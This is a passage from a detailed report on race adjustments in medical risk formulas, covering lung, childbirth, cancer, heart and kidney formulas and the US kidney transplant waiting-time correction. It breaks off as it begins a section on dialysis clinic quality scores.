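In April 2023 the American Thoracic Society, which represents US lung specialists, recommended the race-neutral equations. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *How to cover the new race-free lung function calculator* describes a 2024 study by Diao and colleagues that projected what would happen if everyone adopted these equations. The researchers applied both sets of equations to data on 369,077 people, scaled the results up to the US population, and estimated that about 12.5 million people could gain or lose a finding of impaired breathing.

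| Projected change | Black people | White people |
|---|---|---|
| Findings of low lung volume without blocked airways | 2.34 million more | 5.37 million fewer |
| Moderate or severe chronic obstructive lung disease | 428,000 more | 1.10 million fewer |
| Adults whose lungs would disqualify them from firefighting | 754,000 more | 1.27 million fewer |
| Yearly disability payments to veterans | $1.10 billion more | $0.52 billion less |

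The firefighting figures include many people who would never apply for the job, and the Department of Veterans Affairs has questioned the study's estimates. The researchers also recalculated the 2020 waiting list for lung transplants and found that Asian and Black candidates would have waited an average of 4.3 days less, and Hispanic and White candidates 1.1 days more. The transplant system has since stopped using spirometry to rank candidates.

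These changes are large even though the two sets of equations were similarly good at ranking people by their risk of symptoms, hospital admission and death. Diagnoses and payments depend on cut-offs, and the race-neutral equations move many people across them. At the usual cut-off for an abnormal result, the race-neutral equations flagged more Black participants who had or developed health problems, but also more who did not. Among White and Hispanic participants, they flagged fewer of both.

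Diao and colleagues therefore leave open how many of the 2.34 million new findings reflect disease that had been missed. They also explain why the old adjustment could pass a fairness check. If the "healthy" Black people in the data had undetected lung damage, adding a race term would make the formula fit their readings better and appear less biased, while hiding the damage.

A new diagnosis may lead to tests, treatment or compensation that a patient was denied under the old equation. Moffett, Bowerman and colleagues (2023), in *Global, Race-Neutral Reference Equations and Pulmonary Function Test Interpretation*, found that switching to a race-neutral equation raised the number of Black people identified with restrictive impairment, meaning lungs that hold too little air, by nearly 40% in the group they studied. But a newly diagnosed patient still breathes the same air and has the same insurance,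 and may live hours from the nearest lung specialist. The diagnosis could even keep someone from becoming a firefighter because of lung damage caused by bad air in childhood.

The finding can also keep a patient from getting treatment, because surgeons hesitate to remove part of a lung from someone who seems to have little lung capacity to spare. Horsfall and colleagues describe a study that gave American surgeons hypothetical cases. The share of Black patients they would refer for lung cancer surgery fell from 79% to 53% when the results were race-neutral. Some of the patients no longer referred would avoid an operation too dangerous for them, but others would miss a chance of a cure.

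Across a whole city, race-neutral equations reveal impaired breathing among Black residents whose lungs the old equations classified as normal. However, they also remove millions of findings of impairment among White people, even though no one's breathing has changed. A health department that compared the years before and after the switch might wrongly conclude that impairment had risen sharply among Black residents and fallen among White residents. It could avoid this mistake by applying the same equation to all the years.

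### The calculator for birth after a caesarean

A woman who has had a caesarean can often choose between planning another one and trying for a vaginal birth. A vaginal birth usually means a shorter recovery and a lower risk of infection and heavy bleeding, but some attempts fail and end in surgery. To help with this choice, researchers built a calculator that estimates the chance of success. Its original inputs included age, body mass index, earlier vaginal births, the reason for the previous caesarean, and race and ethnicity, according to Coots and colleagues.

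This calculator gave Black and Hispanic women lower chances than White women whose answers were otherwise identical. *Promoting Equity In Clinical Decision Making* (Hernandez-Boussard, Siddique and colleagues, 2023) reports that the calculator halved their odds of receiving a recommendation for vaginal birth. If 70% of White women received one, half the odds would mean that about 54% of Black and Hispanic women did.

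The lower estimates matched the records, in which Black and Hispanic women had fewer successful attempts. But success depends partly on hospital staff, since a doctor decides when to stop waiting and operate. If doctors operated sooner when Black women were in labour, the records would contain fewer successes, and the race term would lower the calculator's predictions as if the cause were the patient rather than her care. Doctors who trusted those predictions might then encourage fewer Black women to try.

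In 2021 the research network responsible for the calculator removed race and added chronic high blood pressure. According to Hernandez-Boussard and colleagues, higher rates of that condition explained the differences in risk that the race term had captured. A Black woman with normal blood pressure now gets the same estimate as a White woman with the same history.

Hernandez-Boussard and colleagues call the new version more accurate for all patients, but Coots and colleagues describe its overall accuracy as comparable to the old version's and point out that its developers did not report accuracy for each racial group. The revision is still an improvement in one respect, because doctors can measure and treat blood pressure. However, it doesn't explain why more Black women have high blood pressure, and a woman whose high blood pressure went untreated because she had no doctor will get a lower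 estimate with no indication of why.

### When a formula without race underestimates risk

The best evidence for keeping a race term comes from colorectal cancer. Zink and colleagues used data on 77,836 adults in the southeastern United States, most of whom had joined the study through community health centres. About 69% were Black. Having a parent or sibling with colorectal cancer normally signals higher risk, but Black participants reported such a relative less often than White participants (5.9% compared with 8.4%), even though they had slightly more cancer. They were also more likely to say they didn't know.

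The researchers built two models of the ten-year risk of developing the cancer. One left out race, while the other included it and let the weight of family history differ between Black and White participants.

| | Model without race | Model with race |
|---|---|---|
| Odds of cancer with a known family history, compared with none, for White participants | 1.26 times | 1.80 times |
| The same comparison for Black participants | 1.26 times | 1.02 times |
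| Odds for Black compared with White participants, when neither has a known family history | Equal by design | 1.38 times |
| Black share of the half of participants at highest predicted risk | 66.1% | 74.4% |

The model without race underestimated risk for Black participants and overestimated it for White participants. Adding race hardly improved the ranking within each group (AUROC among Black participants rose from 0.608 to 0.611). But if a clinic invited the half of patients at highest predicted risk for screening, adding race would move about 83 of every 1,000 invitations from White to Black patients. *Risk prediction of advanced colorectal neoplasia varies by race* found a similar pattern in other data, where family history helped predict cancers and advanced growths in European Americans but was not retained in the model for African Americans.

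Zink and colleagues call poorer recording of Black patients' family history an important contributor. A doctor may not have asked, or a patient may not know what a parent died of, so a blank record is less reassuring for a Black patient. Their result held when they added education, income and insurance to the model.

Missing histories can't be the whole explanation, though. If 8.4% of Black participants had an affected relative but only 5.9% reported it, fewer than 3% of those without a reported history would be in the wrong category. That would weaken the effect of family history from 1.80 to about 1.76, not to 1.02. Other errors in the records may have contributed, or chance, since the estimate for Black participants is compatible with values from 0.75 to 1.34. The researchers name screening, access to care and environmental exposure as likely reasons for the higher odds among Black participants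 with no known family history.

The race term combines all of these causes into one number. This makes the predictions fairer, but a manager told that the term "corrects for data quality" might pay for a better questionnaire when the main problem was that patients were getting too few colonoscopies.

### Mixed results for cancer recurrence

Khor, Haupt and colleagues (2023), in *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence*, studied 4,230 people who had surgery for colorectal cancer between 2008 and 2013. Although all of them had insurance and care through Kaiser Permanente in Southern California, the cancer returned within three years in 13.8% of Black patients, 13.0% of Hispanic patients, 12.5% of Asian and Pacific Islander patients and 9.5% of White patients.

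The researchers compared a model without race with one that included race and let its effect vary by cancer stage. Patients with a predicted risk of recurrence above 5% would get closer follow-up. The net benefit in the table weighs recurrences caught against unnecessary follow-up, as a percentage of the best possible result.

| | White | Black | Hispanic | Asian or Pacific Islander |
|---|---|---|---|---|
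| Recurrences missed, without race | 3.1% | 8.3% | 12.0% | 10.0% |
| Recurrences missed, with race | 7.9% | 7.0% | 9.2% | 1.6% |
| False alarms, without race | 69.1% | 65.0% | 70.0% | 64.4% |
| False alarms, with race | 64.1% | 74.9% | 75.7% | 81.9% |
| Net benefit, without race | 62.7% | 72.5% | 65.2% | 65.7% |
| Net benefit, with race | 60.4% | 70.9% | 66.2% | 67.5% |

Khor and colleagues conclude that simply leaving race out may produce worse predictions and worse care for minority patients. Their numbers support this for Hispanic and Asian patients. For Black patients, adding race made the predicted risks match the actual ones more closely but slightly reduced the net benefit.

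The groups were also small. Given the number of recurrences in each group, adding race would mean missing about ten more recurrences among White patients and nine or ten fewer among everyone else. The gap therefore narrowed partly because the model did worse for White patients. Two other, more complex models, one of which treated each racial group separately, did no better overall.

Khor and colleagues call including race a "practical but short-term solution" that should not replace work on the causes of unequal recurrence. They also warn that a formula without race can draw attention away from those causes, citing research in which race-free kidney equations made the gap between Black and White patients in kidney failure and death look smaller.

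### Statins and the race-free heart equations

Doctors use heart-risk equations to decide who should consider statins, which lower cholesterol. The previous US equations used race and gave Black patients a higher estimated risk than others with the same risk factors. KFF's *Use of Race in Clinical Diagnosis and Decision Making* listed the possible harm as prescribing statins disproportionately to Black patients. The newer PREVENT equations leave race out and use a measure of social deprivation in the patient's postcode instead.

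Critics now worry about the opposite harm. Coots and colleagues cite another study by Diao and colleagues estimating that switching to PREVENT would reduce eligibility for statins and blood pressure drugs for about 17 million US adults. The change would affect a larger share of Black adults than of White adults.

Whether those people would be worse off depends on how accurate the old equations were. Coots and colleagues report that the equations overestimated risk in every racial group, probably because smoking has declined and care has improved since researchers collected the data. PREVENT's developers report that its predictions fit Black patients well even though it doesn't use race. Most people who lose eligibility would also be close to the cut-off, where the expected benefit of a drug is small. Even so, if treatment would have prevented one heart attack per 1,000 of these people over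 ten years, the switch would mean 17,000 more heart attacks. The 17 million figure also doesn't isolate the effect of dropping race, because PREVENT introduced newer data and other changes at the same time.

In another heart formula, the race term may reflect a barrier to care. The American Heart Association's Get With The Guidelines score predicts whether a patient admitted with heart failure will die in hospital, and it helps doctors decide who needs intensive or specialist care. It gives Black patients a lower risk because fewer of them died in the original data. Coots and colleagues suggest this may be because patients who already see a cardiologist are more likely to get into a hospital's cardiology service, and fewer Black patients see one. The Black patients who did get in may have been unusually well cared for. If so, the score makes being Black look protective when the lower death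 rate came from unequal access to cardiologists. Using the score in a hospital for poor and uninsured patients could direct intensive care away from Black patients who need it.

### The dispute over including race

Those who want race removed from formulas consider it a poor stand-in for whatever causes the difference. Hernandez-Boussard and colleagues point out that genetic differences within a racial group may be larger than those between groups. A race term gives the same correction to a Black lawyer from a clean suburb and a Black labourer who grew up beside a motorway. Patients of mixed descent may fit no category, or a clerk may choose one for them. Horsfall and colleagues add that race terms encourage doctors to think of biology first and to neglect poverty and racism.

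People who favor keeping race in the formulas agree that it is a social category. They argue that race can be informative for that reason, because it can stand in for bad air, missed screening tests and other conditions that nobody recorded. Removing it, they say, leaves those conditions in place and gives sicker people lower scores. They would keep race until hospitals record the conditions themselves.

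Supporters and critics of including race are often talking about different kinds of formula. A cancer model predicts an outcome that researchers can later observe, so they can test whether including race improves the prediction. A lung equation defines healthy lung function, and if a group's own members set that standard, the equation will always look accurate for the group, however unhealthy their surroundings. The case for including race is therefore much stronger in a cancer model than in a lung equation.

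The consequences of a high score also matter. Overestimating cancer risk might lead to an unnecessary colonoscopy, which has downsides but may be worth it, while underestimating lung function might rule out surgery. Khor and colleagues add that aiming to treat similar patients alike favours leaving race out, whereas aiming to give disadvantaged groups more help can favour keeping it in.

Coots and colleagues suggest judging each formula by what it does for patients, and their own example shows that including race can matter less than the argument suggests. Their diabetes model without race was badly calibrated, but 94% of people would get the same screening advice from a model with race. The others were mostly near the cut-off, where screening makes little difference to expected welfare. Adding race improved overall benefit by only about 0.2%. They did not measure harms such as stigma, which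 could outweigh a gain that small.

Official advice has moved towards deciding case by case. Horsfall and colleagues report that the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, a US government body, concluded in 2024 that the effects of removing race depend on the clinical setting. A panel of 14 experts and stakeholders has also advised against removing race without first checking the consequences. Hernandez-Boussard and colleagues take a middle position they call "race-aware", which rejects race as a sign of biology but accepts its use to counter the effects of racism.

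Developers can test whether race is standing in for a suspected cause by adding a direct measure of that cause and checking whether race still improves predictions. Adding blood pressure made race unnecessary in the childbirth calculator, but adding income, education and insurance did not do so in the colorectal data. When race still improves predictions, developers have reason to keep looking for what it stands for.

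### How far removal has gone

By late 2026 many medical bodies had dropped race adjustments, but not all hospitals had followed. In November, KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026) reported that a growing number of specialties and institutions were moving away from race-based tools. In October, McGovern's *From Equation to Equity* (2026) reported that, five years after the release of the race-free kidney equation, health systems had adopted it unevenly. In June, WFSU News' *Race-adjusted medical test scores harm Black patients* (2026) raised the question of why doctors still used such scores.

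Pediatrics was early to move away from race-based medicine. According to the Children's Hospital Association's *Eliminating Race-Based Medicine* (2024), the American Academy of Pediatrics called for an end to the practice in 2022. The academy has since revised a guideline that treated Black children as less likely to have urinary tract infections.

Lung testing shows how slowly a national recommendation can spread. *The Time for Race-Neutral Pulmonary Function Norms is Now* reports that six of eight facilities in one region of the veterans' health system had switched to race-neutral equations, and it raises concerns about the national office's position. Workers' compensation has taken longer to change. Mass General Brigham's *Efforts Underway to End Race-Based Assessments of Lung Function* explains that most US states assess claims with American Medical Association guides, which still recommended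 race-based equations in 2025. The association plans to remove them in its next update. A compensation official could therefore judge a Black worker's lungs normal even though a hospital had found them impaired.

Cities have organized their own campaigns. In Philadelphia, a coalition of 13 health systems began with 15 tools to review, listed in Healthcare Innovation's *Philadelphia Coalition to Eliminate Race-Based Clinical Decision Support Adjustments*. Temple Health, a member, reported that by October 2024 the coalition had removed race from the tests for kidney and lung function, the childbirth calculator and the guidelines for anaemia in pregnancy. Jaya Aysola of the coalition told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) that "we must now examine the downstream care impacts of our changes".

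CMSS (2023), the council of US medical specialty societies, lists obstacles to replacing a formula, including finding data to test alternatives, changing doctors' habits and explaining new results to patients. New York City's coalition prioritized three formulas, for kidney function, lung function and birth after a caesarean. The New York City Health Department reported that the coalition removed race from one of them across seven health systems in its first two years. Of the eight institutions that chose to work on lung tests, five were still planning the change in 2024, according to the Digital Medicine Society.

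The New York institutions that chose the childbirth calculator found that their doctors hardly used it, but that race often influenced how those doctors advised women. Removing race from the software would have let the hospitals report a race-free calculator without changing these conversations, so the coalition focused on how doctors and women make the decision together.

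## What the kidney transplant waiting-time correction changed

Kidney medicine dropped race from its kidney function formula, and the US transplant system also ordered hospitals to find the Black patients whom the old formula had kept waiting and credit them with the lost time. Rohan Khazanchi, the Boston physician who led the main study of the results, said nobody had tried this on a national scale before (Oza, 2026, *Removing race from kidney function algorithm helped more Black patients access transplants*).

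### How the formula delayed transplants

Healthy kidneys filter a waste compound called creatinine out of the blood. Doctors can't easily measure how fast this happens, so laboratories estimate it with an equation that uses the creatinine level in a blood sample and the patient's age and sex. The result, called the estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR), corresponds roughly to the percentage of kidney function a person has left.

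From 1999, the standard equations also raised the result for Black patients. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation*, by Joy Obayemi and colleagues, reports that the first widely used equation added 21% and a later one 16%. The original developers argued that Black people had more muscle on average, and muscle produces creatinine. Laboratories typically printed two results, one for Black patients and one for everyone else, according to HCPLive's *How Rewriting Race-Based GFR Equations Changed Kidney Transplant Access* (2026).

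The higher estimate mattered most near an eGFR of 20. An adult who registers for a transplant starts to gain waiting time once their eGFR is 20 or lower, or from the day they began regular dialysis if that was earlier (Howell, 2023, *6 Month Waiting Time Modification/ 1 Year Race-Neutral eGFR Calculations Monitoring Report*). Waiting time largely determines who is offered a kidney from a deceased donor.

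Suppose a Black patient's eGFR is 18 before any race adjustment. The later equation multiplies it by 1.16, which gives 20.9. That is above the cutoff of 20, so the patient does not qualify, although a White patient with the same age, sex and creatinine does. The Black patient has to wait until the unadjusted figure falls to 17.2. If it drops by two points a year, the delay between reaching 20 and reaching 17.2 is about 17 months. Under the older 21% adjustment, the delay is about 21 months.

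Many patients spend such delays on dialysis. The Markup's *Is the patient Black?* (2025) describes Craig Merritt, who had four hours of dialysis three days a week and, after three years, wondered whether he would die waiting. When the article appeared, about 92,000 Americans were on the kidney waiting list, roughly 27,000 of them Black.

### The dispute among kidney specialists

Specialists argued for years over whether to drop the race adjustment. Those who wanted to keep it pointed to studies in which Black participants had higher creatinine levels than other participants. If their kidneys worked just as well, an equation without race would make them look sicker than they were. Obayemi and colleagues report that some saw removal as an unscientific concession to campaigners for racial justice. Others thought it was unscientific to sort patients into Black and not Black without considering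 ancestry or living conditions.

The adjustment's defenders may not have intended to disadvantage Black patients. David Jones, a Harvard historian of medicine, told The Markup that many race-based tools began as well-meant attempts to tailor care to Black patients, but people did not check carefully enough how the tools worked in practice.

In 2020 the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology set up a task force, which included two African American patients. After ten months it unanimously recommended a new creatinine equation without race, the 2021 CKD-EPI equation, according to the National Kidney Foundation's *Removing Race from Diagnosing Kidney Disease and Addressing Health Inequities*. It also recommended wider use of cystatin C, another substance in the blood that indicates how well the kidneys filter. An older equation that combined the two substances had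 needed a race adjustment of only 8%. The American Society of Transplantation's *A unifying approach for GFR estimation* supports both recommendations and notes that an equation using both substances is more accurate than one using either alone.

In UCSF's *For Black Patients, Nixing ‘Race Adjustment’ May Improve Kidney Transplant Odds* (2022), the researcher Ku says that the race-free creatinine equation may do the most to narrow racial differences in the waiting time patients can build up before dialysis. The combined equation, though more accurate, still left a difference. Ku wanted other researchers to confirm this in other groups of patients.

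McGovern reports that at Cook County Health in Chicago, where most patients are Black or Latino, 20% to 30% of patients pay for their own care, so staff also had to weigh the price of adding a cystatin C test. Nobody there opposed the new equation, though it led to hard conversations with patients who learned that they had chronic kidney disease. Pharmacy leaders at a health system in Washington State objected at first because they worried about drug doses.

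Vanessa Grubbs, a kidney specialist who supported the change, told Oza that some opponents had argued it would not resolve disparities in kidney disease. They were right, but that is a poor reason to keep a formula that delays transplants, just as it is a poor reason to reject partial fixes elsewhere.

### The ban and the search through old records

On July 27, 2022, the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which runs the US waiting list, took the first of two steps by banning race-based eGFR formulas for transplant listing. Hospitals could use any formula without a race term, according to *Early Trends in US Waitlist Outcomes under OPTN Waiting Time Modifications*, by Lyden, Miller and colleagues. The ban helped Black patients who had yet to qualify, but those already on the list were still credited with too little waiting time.

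The second rule, which took effect on January 5, 2023, gave every kidney transplant programme a year to do the following:

1. Tell everyone on its list about the policy.
2. Search Black candidates' records for an old test that put their eGFR above 20 with the race adjustment, but at 20 or below without it.
3. Send the evidence to the OPTN, which moves the start of the patient's waiting time back to the date of that test.
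4. Certify that it has finished the search.

Programmes must also check Black candidates who join the list later. Patients can sometimes supply the records themselves, as OPTN's *Waiting time modifications for candidates affected by race-inclusive eGFR calculations* explains.

Progress was slow at first. After six months, Howell counted 6,103 completed corrections and 338 incomplete ones, some of which lacked dates or laboratory values. Only 12 of 232 active programmes had certified that they were done. By January 2024 the OPTN had processed 14,494 corrections.

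The correction can start a patient's waiting time years before they registered, which the ordinary rule normally allows only for patients on dialysis. It assumes that the patient would have joined the list as soon as they qualified, but many would have taken longer because a doctor has to refer them and a transplant centre has to assess them. The correction can therefore make up for some delays that the formula did not cause, though only for patients who had the right blood test at the time.

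### What happened to transplant rates

Khazanchi and colleagues published their quasi-experimental study in JAMA Internal Medicine in March 2026. It compared transplant rates before and after the policy began, rather than assigning people to groups at random. The researchers followed the rate from January 2022 to June 2025 and measured how far it jumped when the policy began and whether its trend then changed. Candidates who were not Black served as a comparison. The figures below come from HCPLive.

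| | Black candidates | All other candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Number of candidates | 56,344 | 124,970 |
| Change when the policy began, per 1,000 listings | 5.3 more transplants | No significant change |
| 95% confidence interval | 3.5 to 7.0 more | 1.8 fewer to 0.7 more |
| Trend afterwards, per 1,000 listings | 0.10 fewer each month | 0.10 fewer each month |

By June 2025, 21,119 people had received a total of 51,061 years of extra waiting time. The median gain was 1.7 years and the average was 2.4 years. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test* reports that 7,484 of them received a kidney during the study, although some would have received one without the extra time.

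The transplant rate for Black candidates rose initially, levelled off, and then fell slightly. The rate for other candidates fell at the same pace, so the later decline probably had a cause that affected everyone. It does not suggest that the benefit of the correction was wearing off.

The type of transplant is also evidence that the policy caused the rise. Transplants from dead donors became more common among Black candidates, while transplants from living donors did not change significantly. This pattern is expected because a living donor usually gives a kidney to a particular person, regardless of that person's place in the queue.

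Still, the researchers had only a year of data from before the policy, and the ban on race-based formulas took effect partway through that year. Lyden and colleagues provide some reassurance with a study of 166,099 adults who were on the waiting list during the 14 months before or after the policy began. After adjusting for insurance, education, time on dialysis and other differences, they found that transplants from deceased donors rose significantly for Black candidates but not for similar candidates of other races.

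Simple before-and-after comparisons are less reliable. *2 Year Race-Neutral eGFR Calculations Monitoring Report* (Li, 2024) gives the chance of receiving a deceased donor's kidney within a year of joining the list, for people who joined in the year before or the year after the July 2022 ban.

| | Joined before the ban | Joined after the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 23.7% | 26.9% |
| White | 20.6% | 21.8% |
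| Hispanic | 23.0% | 23.9% |
| Asian | 18.0% | 21.3% |

The chance rose by about three percentage points for Black candidates, but it rose just as much for Asian candidates, who received no correction.

There is no clear evidence yet that the correction has reduced deaths. Deaths among Black candidates on the list fell from 5.14 per 100 patient-years in the two years before the ban to 4.27 in the two years after it, but Li notes that they fell in every other group too. Lyden and colleagues saw no apparent difference in mortality between Black candidates and others after the correction. Obayemi and colleagues write that the extra time "undoubtedly saved the lives" of Black patients. This is plausible, because people generally live longer with a transplant than on dialysis, but none of these studies has measured it.

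### More kidneys to go round

An editorial published with Khazanchi's study said the results debunked "faulty zero-sum concerns", the fear that more transplants for Black patients would leave fewer for everyone else. Khazanchi was more careful, telling Oza that other groups may have avoided a loss because more kidneys became available after the policy began.

The number of White kidney recipients rose after the July 2022 ban, even though their share of transplants fell, because the total number of transplants grew. In the OPTN's figures, Li counted 49,296 kidney transplants in the two years before the ban and 54,621 in the two years after it, an increase of 11%. White recipients went from 20,998 (42.6%) to 21,843 (40.0%). If the total had stayed at 49,296 and the shares had changed in the same way, there would have been about 1,300 fewer White recipients than before.

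The correction did not cause that whole shift, since White patients also made up a smaller share of the people joining the list. But each kidney can go to only one person, so moving someone up the queue makes somebody else wait longer unless the supply grows. That can be fair if the others were ahead only because of a biased formula, but it still leaves them worse off.

### Who missed out at one hospital

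National totals don't show why so many Black candidates received no extra waiting time. Obayemi and colleagues examined the records of 274 Black patients at Northwestern Medicine in Chicago whom the transplant network had identified as possible candidates for extra time.

| What happened | Patients |
|---|---|
| Received extra waiting time | 109 |
| Had no qualifying laboratory record that the hospital could see | 104 |
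| Had already received a transplant | 26 |
| Had left the list | 26 |
| Had died | 9 |

Of the 213 people who were still waiting, about half received waiting-time credit and half lacked the record needed to get it. A missing record does not prove that the formula had delayed the patient. The patient may have been tested at another clinic or not at all, or their kidneys may have failed too suddenly for the adjustment to matter.

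The article swaps the mean and the median in places. The 109 patients gained a total of 298.45 years, so the mean was 2.74 years and the median must be the other figure, 1.68 years, which is almost the same as the national median. Because of this mix-up, the article describes the median gain as larger than the 1.9-year delay that earlier researchers had predicted, when it was slightly smaller.

Patients who received extra waiting time and those who did not lived in similarly deprived areas, with average scores of 54.8 and 56.0 on the 100-point Area Deprivation Index. About 57% of each group had public insurance. Neither difference was statistically significant. This is mildly encouraging, but the study was small, and it used postcodes to estimate deprivation. It also included only people already on the waiting list of a large transplant centre, so it can't show whether poverty had kept others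 off the list.

The two groups differed in which blood tests the hospital had. For 53% of the patients who received no waiting-time credit, the available results came from tests taken during regular dialysis, compared with 33% of those who received credit. Tests taken after dialysis began are too late to show when someone first qualified. Older results may be in records the transplant centre can't search, such as those of a family doctor, an emergency department or a commercial laboratory.

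Some of those results may no longer exist. Obayemi and colleagues cite reports that clinics and health systems had erased old race-based eGFR values. A clinic might do this to clear a discredited formula's results from its records, but it also destroys the evidence a patient needs to reclaim lost waiting time. The fairness fix then hides an earlier injustice, though nobody seems to know how often this has happened.

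### Why the reported shares differ

Published estimates of how many Black candidates received time range from about a quarter to over a half, partly because researchers counted different people.

| Source | Share who received time | Counted out of |
|---|---|---|
| Khazanchi's study, as Oza reports it | 27% | Black patients |
| Khazanchi's published totals | 37% | 21,119 corrections divided by 56,344 Black candidates |
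| Schold's study | 32% | Black candidates' listings |
| Obayemi and colleagues | 40% | 274 Black patients at one hospital |

The 37% figure is probably misleading because it divides 21,119 corrections, which may include inactive candidates, by the 56,344 candidates in Khazanchi's analysis, who were all active on the list. If the 27% figure refers to active candidates, about 15,200 of them received waiting time, and the other 5,900 or so corrections went to people outside the analysis.

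The 32% comes from Jesse Schold, a transplant researcher at the University of Colorado, who studied national data for about a year after the policy began. Glasgow (2026), in *A Race-Inclusive Policy Kept Many Black Patients Off the Kidney Transplant Waiting*, describes the figure as a share of listings, and a patient who registers at two hospitals has two listings. Patients who received waiting time were more often older, female and heavier, and they later received kidneys from deceased donors at a significantly higher rate.

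Two other hospitals reported shares of 26% and 54.3%. All of these calculations include some people whom the formula never delayed, so Schold's figure does not show that the other 68% were denied time they were owed. The number of people who were denied time is unknown.

### The advantage of steady earlier care

The correction requires a blood test from a particular stage of the disease, when the patient's unadjusted eGFR was between 17.2 and 20 under the 16% adjustment. A patient with a lower value would have qualified for waiting time even with the adjustment, and one with a higher value would not have qualified even without it.

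A yearly blood test is certain to catch a patient who loses two points a year, because they spend about 17 months in that range. The same test has only about a 28% chance of catching someone who loses ten points a year and passes through the range in little more than three months, and a patient with no doctor will have no test on record.

At a routine appointment in 2000, a nurse noticed that Merritt had high blood pressure, and a doctor referred him to a kidney specialist. Patients diagnosed this way are likely to have years of test results. Others learn that they have kidney disease only when their kidneys fail, which doctors call "crashing onto dialysis". Khazanchi suggested to The Philadelphia Inquirer that this difference might help explain why fewer than one in three Black candidates received waiting time. He also thought that some transplant centres had more staff to search old records.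 Schold found that the share of patients who received time varied between centres, and told Glasgow that people with better access to care probably had better access to their earlier results.

Suppose two Black patients started dialysis on the same day in 2021 and have the same waiting time. One had yearly check-ups and has a qualifying test from 2019. The other first saw a doctor about kidney disease in an emergency department. After the correction, the first patient has two more years of waiting time than the second. That is fair if the formula kept the first patient off the list. But the second patient also lost time, because they had no doctor, and no rule restores it.

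A comparison of Black and White transplant rates would include gains among Black patients with consistent care but would not show whether those without it had fallen behind. Khazanchi told Oza that some inequities "might be actually getting a little bit worse" under a policy that favours people with consistent care. The concern is reasonable, but nobody has yet published national transplant rates comparing Black patients with and without such care.

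The OPTN's own monitoring can't settle it, because the plan for the two policies covers race, dialysis, deaths and the amount of time awarded, but not income, insurance or whether patients had seen a kidney specialist. The monitoring does track the share of Black candidates who join the list only after starting dialysis, a useful sign of late care. The same report that described better access to transplants put that share at 71% in the two years after the ban, down from 75% in the two years before.

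### The gaps before and after listing

*Identifying when racial and ethnic disparities arise along the continuum* (Clark-Cutaia, Menon and colleagues, 2024) examines where Black patients fall behind. It uses a national registry of 637,951 adults who started dialysis between 2015 and 2020, and also follows people on the transplant list. The table compares Black patients with White patients after adjusting for age, other illnesses and similar factors.

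| Stage | Black patients compared with White patients |
|---|---|
| Hearing about transplants when dialysis begins | 2% more likely |
| Joining the waiting list after dialysis begins | 13% lower rate |
| Receiving a dead donor's kidney once listed | 8% lower rate |
| Receiving a living donor's kidney once listed | 66% lower rate |
| Receiving a transplant before needing dialysis | 65% lower rate |

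Lack of information does not seem to be the main obstacle, although the registry records only whether a clinic said it had informed the patient, not how well. Black and White patients differ more in their earlier care. About 60% of Black patients had seen a kidney specialist before their kidneys failed, compared with 68% of White patients.

The adjustment for age matters because White patients were over six years older on average when they started dialysis, and older people are less likely to be suitable for a transplant. Without the adjustment, Black patients look better off, as 20.5% of them joined the list within five years of starting dialysis, compared with 16.1% of White patients.

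Data from before the correction help explain why it could have only a limited effect. Extra waiting time helps candidates in the queue for a deceased donor's kidney, where the gap was already fairly small. It doesn't help them find a living donor, where the gap was far larger. Within five years of joining the list, 29.9% of White candidates had received a living donor's kidney, compared with 11.4% of Black candidates. Earlier studies pooled in *Sociodemographic Disparities in Adults with Kidney Failure* found a similar pattern, with Black patients' odds of a living-donor transplant 60% lower than White patients' and no clear difference for deceased-donor transplants.

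Black candidates are now more likely than White candidates to receive a dead donor's kidney within a year of joining the list, probably because many join with years of dialysis that count as waiting time. Yet The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that the overall transplant rate is still highest for White patients. Transplants from living donors, which count toward the overall rate, help explain the difference.

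The ban on race-based formulas may have helped more patients avoid dialysis. Among Black transplant recipients, the share who received a kidney before needing dialysis rose from 11.5% in the two years before the ban to 15.0% in the two years after, according to Li. The racial gap is still wide among young patients. In *Association between estimated time with low glomerular filtration rate*, a study of 333 young people with advanced kidney disease, 57% of White patients and 25% of Black patients had a transplant before dialysis. Each extra year with a low eGFR raised the odds of a transplant before dialysis by about 40% to 45%, presumably because it gave the family and doctors more time to arrange one.

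Black patients often lose kidney function faster than White patients, according to Healio's *Changes to waitlist eligibility policies may reduce racial disparities in transplant* (2021). If two patients reach an eGFR of 20 on the same day, a race-free formula treats them alike when they join the list. But if both will need dialysis at 10, a patient who loses two points a year has five years to find a kidney before then, while one who loses five points a year has two.

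An earlier study by Ku found that registering Black patients at a slightly higher level of kidney function than White patients might make access more equal. That would put race back into a rule the OPTN has just removed it from. Letting anyone with rapidly failing kidneys register earlier might bring some of the same benefit without using race, but a hospital would need several past blood tests to know how fast a patient's kidneys were failing.

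Correcting waiting times doesn't help people who never get onto the list. Researchers estimated that about 70,000 Black Americans could benefit from the race-free equation, more than twice the number of Black people on the kidney list in 2025. In ConsultantLive's *OPTN policy gave back time to waitlisted Black kidney candidates*, Pranav Garimella, the American Kidney Fund's chief medical officer, said that getting onto the list remains the challenge, and not only for Black patients.

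## Adjusting clinic quality scores for patients' race or poverty

Many Americans whose kidneys fail spend years on dialysis. Medicare, the public insurance programme that covers most of them, scores clinics on how their patients fare. It publishes some of the scores and cuts payments to clinics that do badly on others. Either adding race to these scores or removing it can hide an inequity, as with the formulas for individual patients.

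A clinic in a poor district might have a higher death rate than one in a rich district because its patients have worse housing and miss treatments when buses are unreliable. If Medicare compares the two death rates directly, it may penalize the first clinic for conditions its staff don't control, and take money from a clinic that poor patients depend on. Statisticians try to avoid this with risk adjustment, which compares each clinic's results with the results expected for similar patients. But if poor patients across the country have been getting inadequate care, the adjusted score counts their extra deaths as expected, and a clinic that gives them the same inadequate care gets an average score.

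### Observed and expected deaths

Medicare compares deaths between clinics using the standardized mortality ratio. The National Quality Forum's *Measure Worksheet 0369* defines it as a clinic's actual deaths among Medicare dialysis patients divided by the deaths that national rates predict for patients like them:

standardized mortality ratio = observed deaths / expected deaths.

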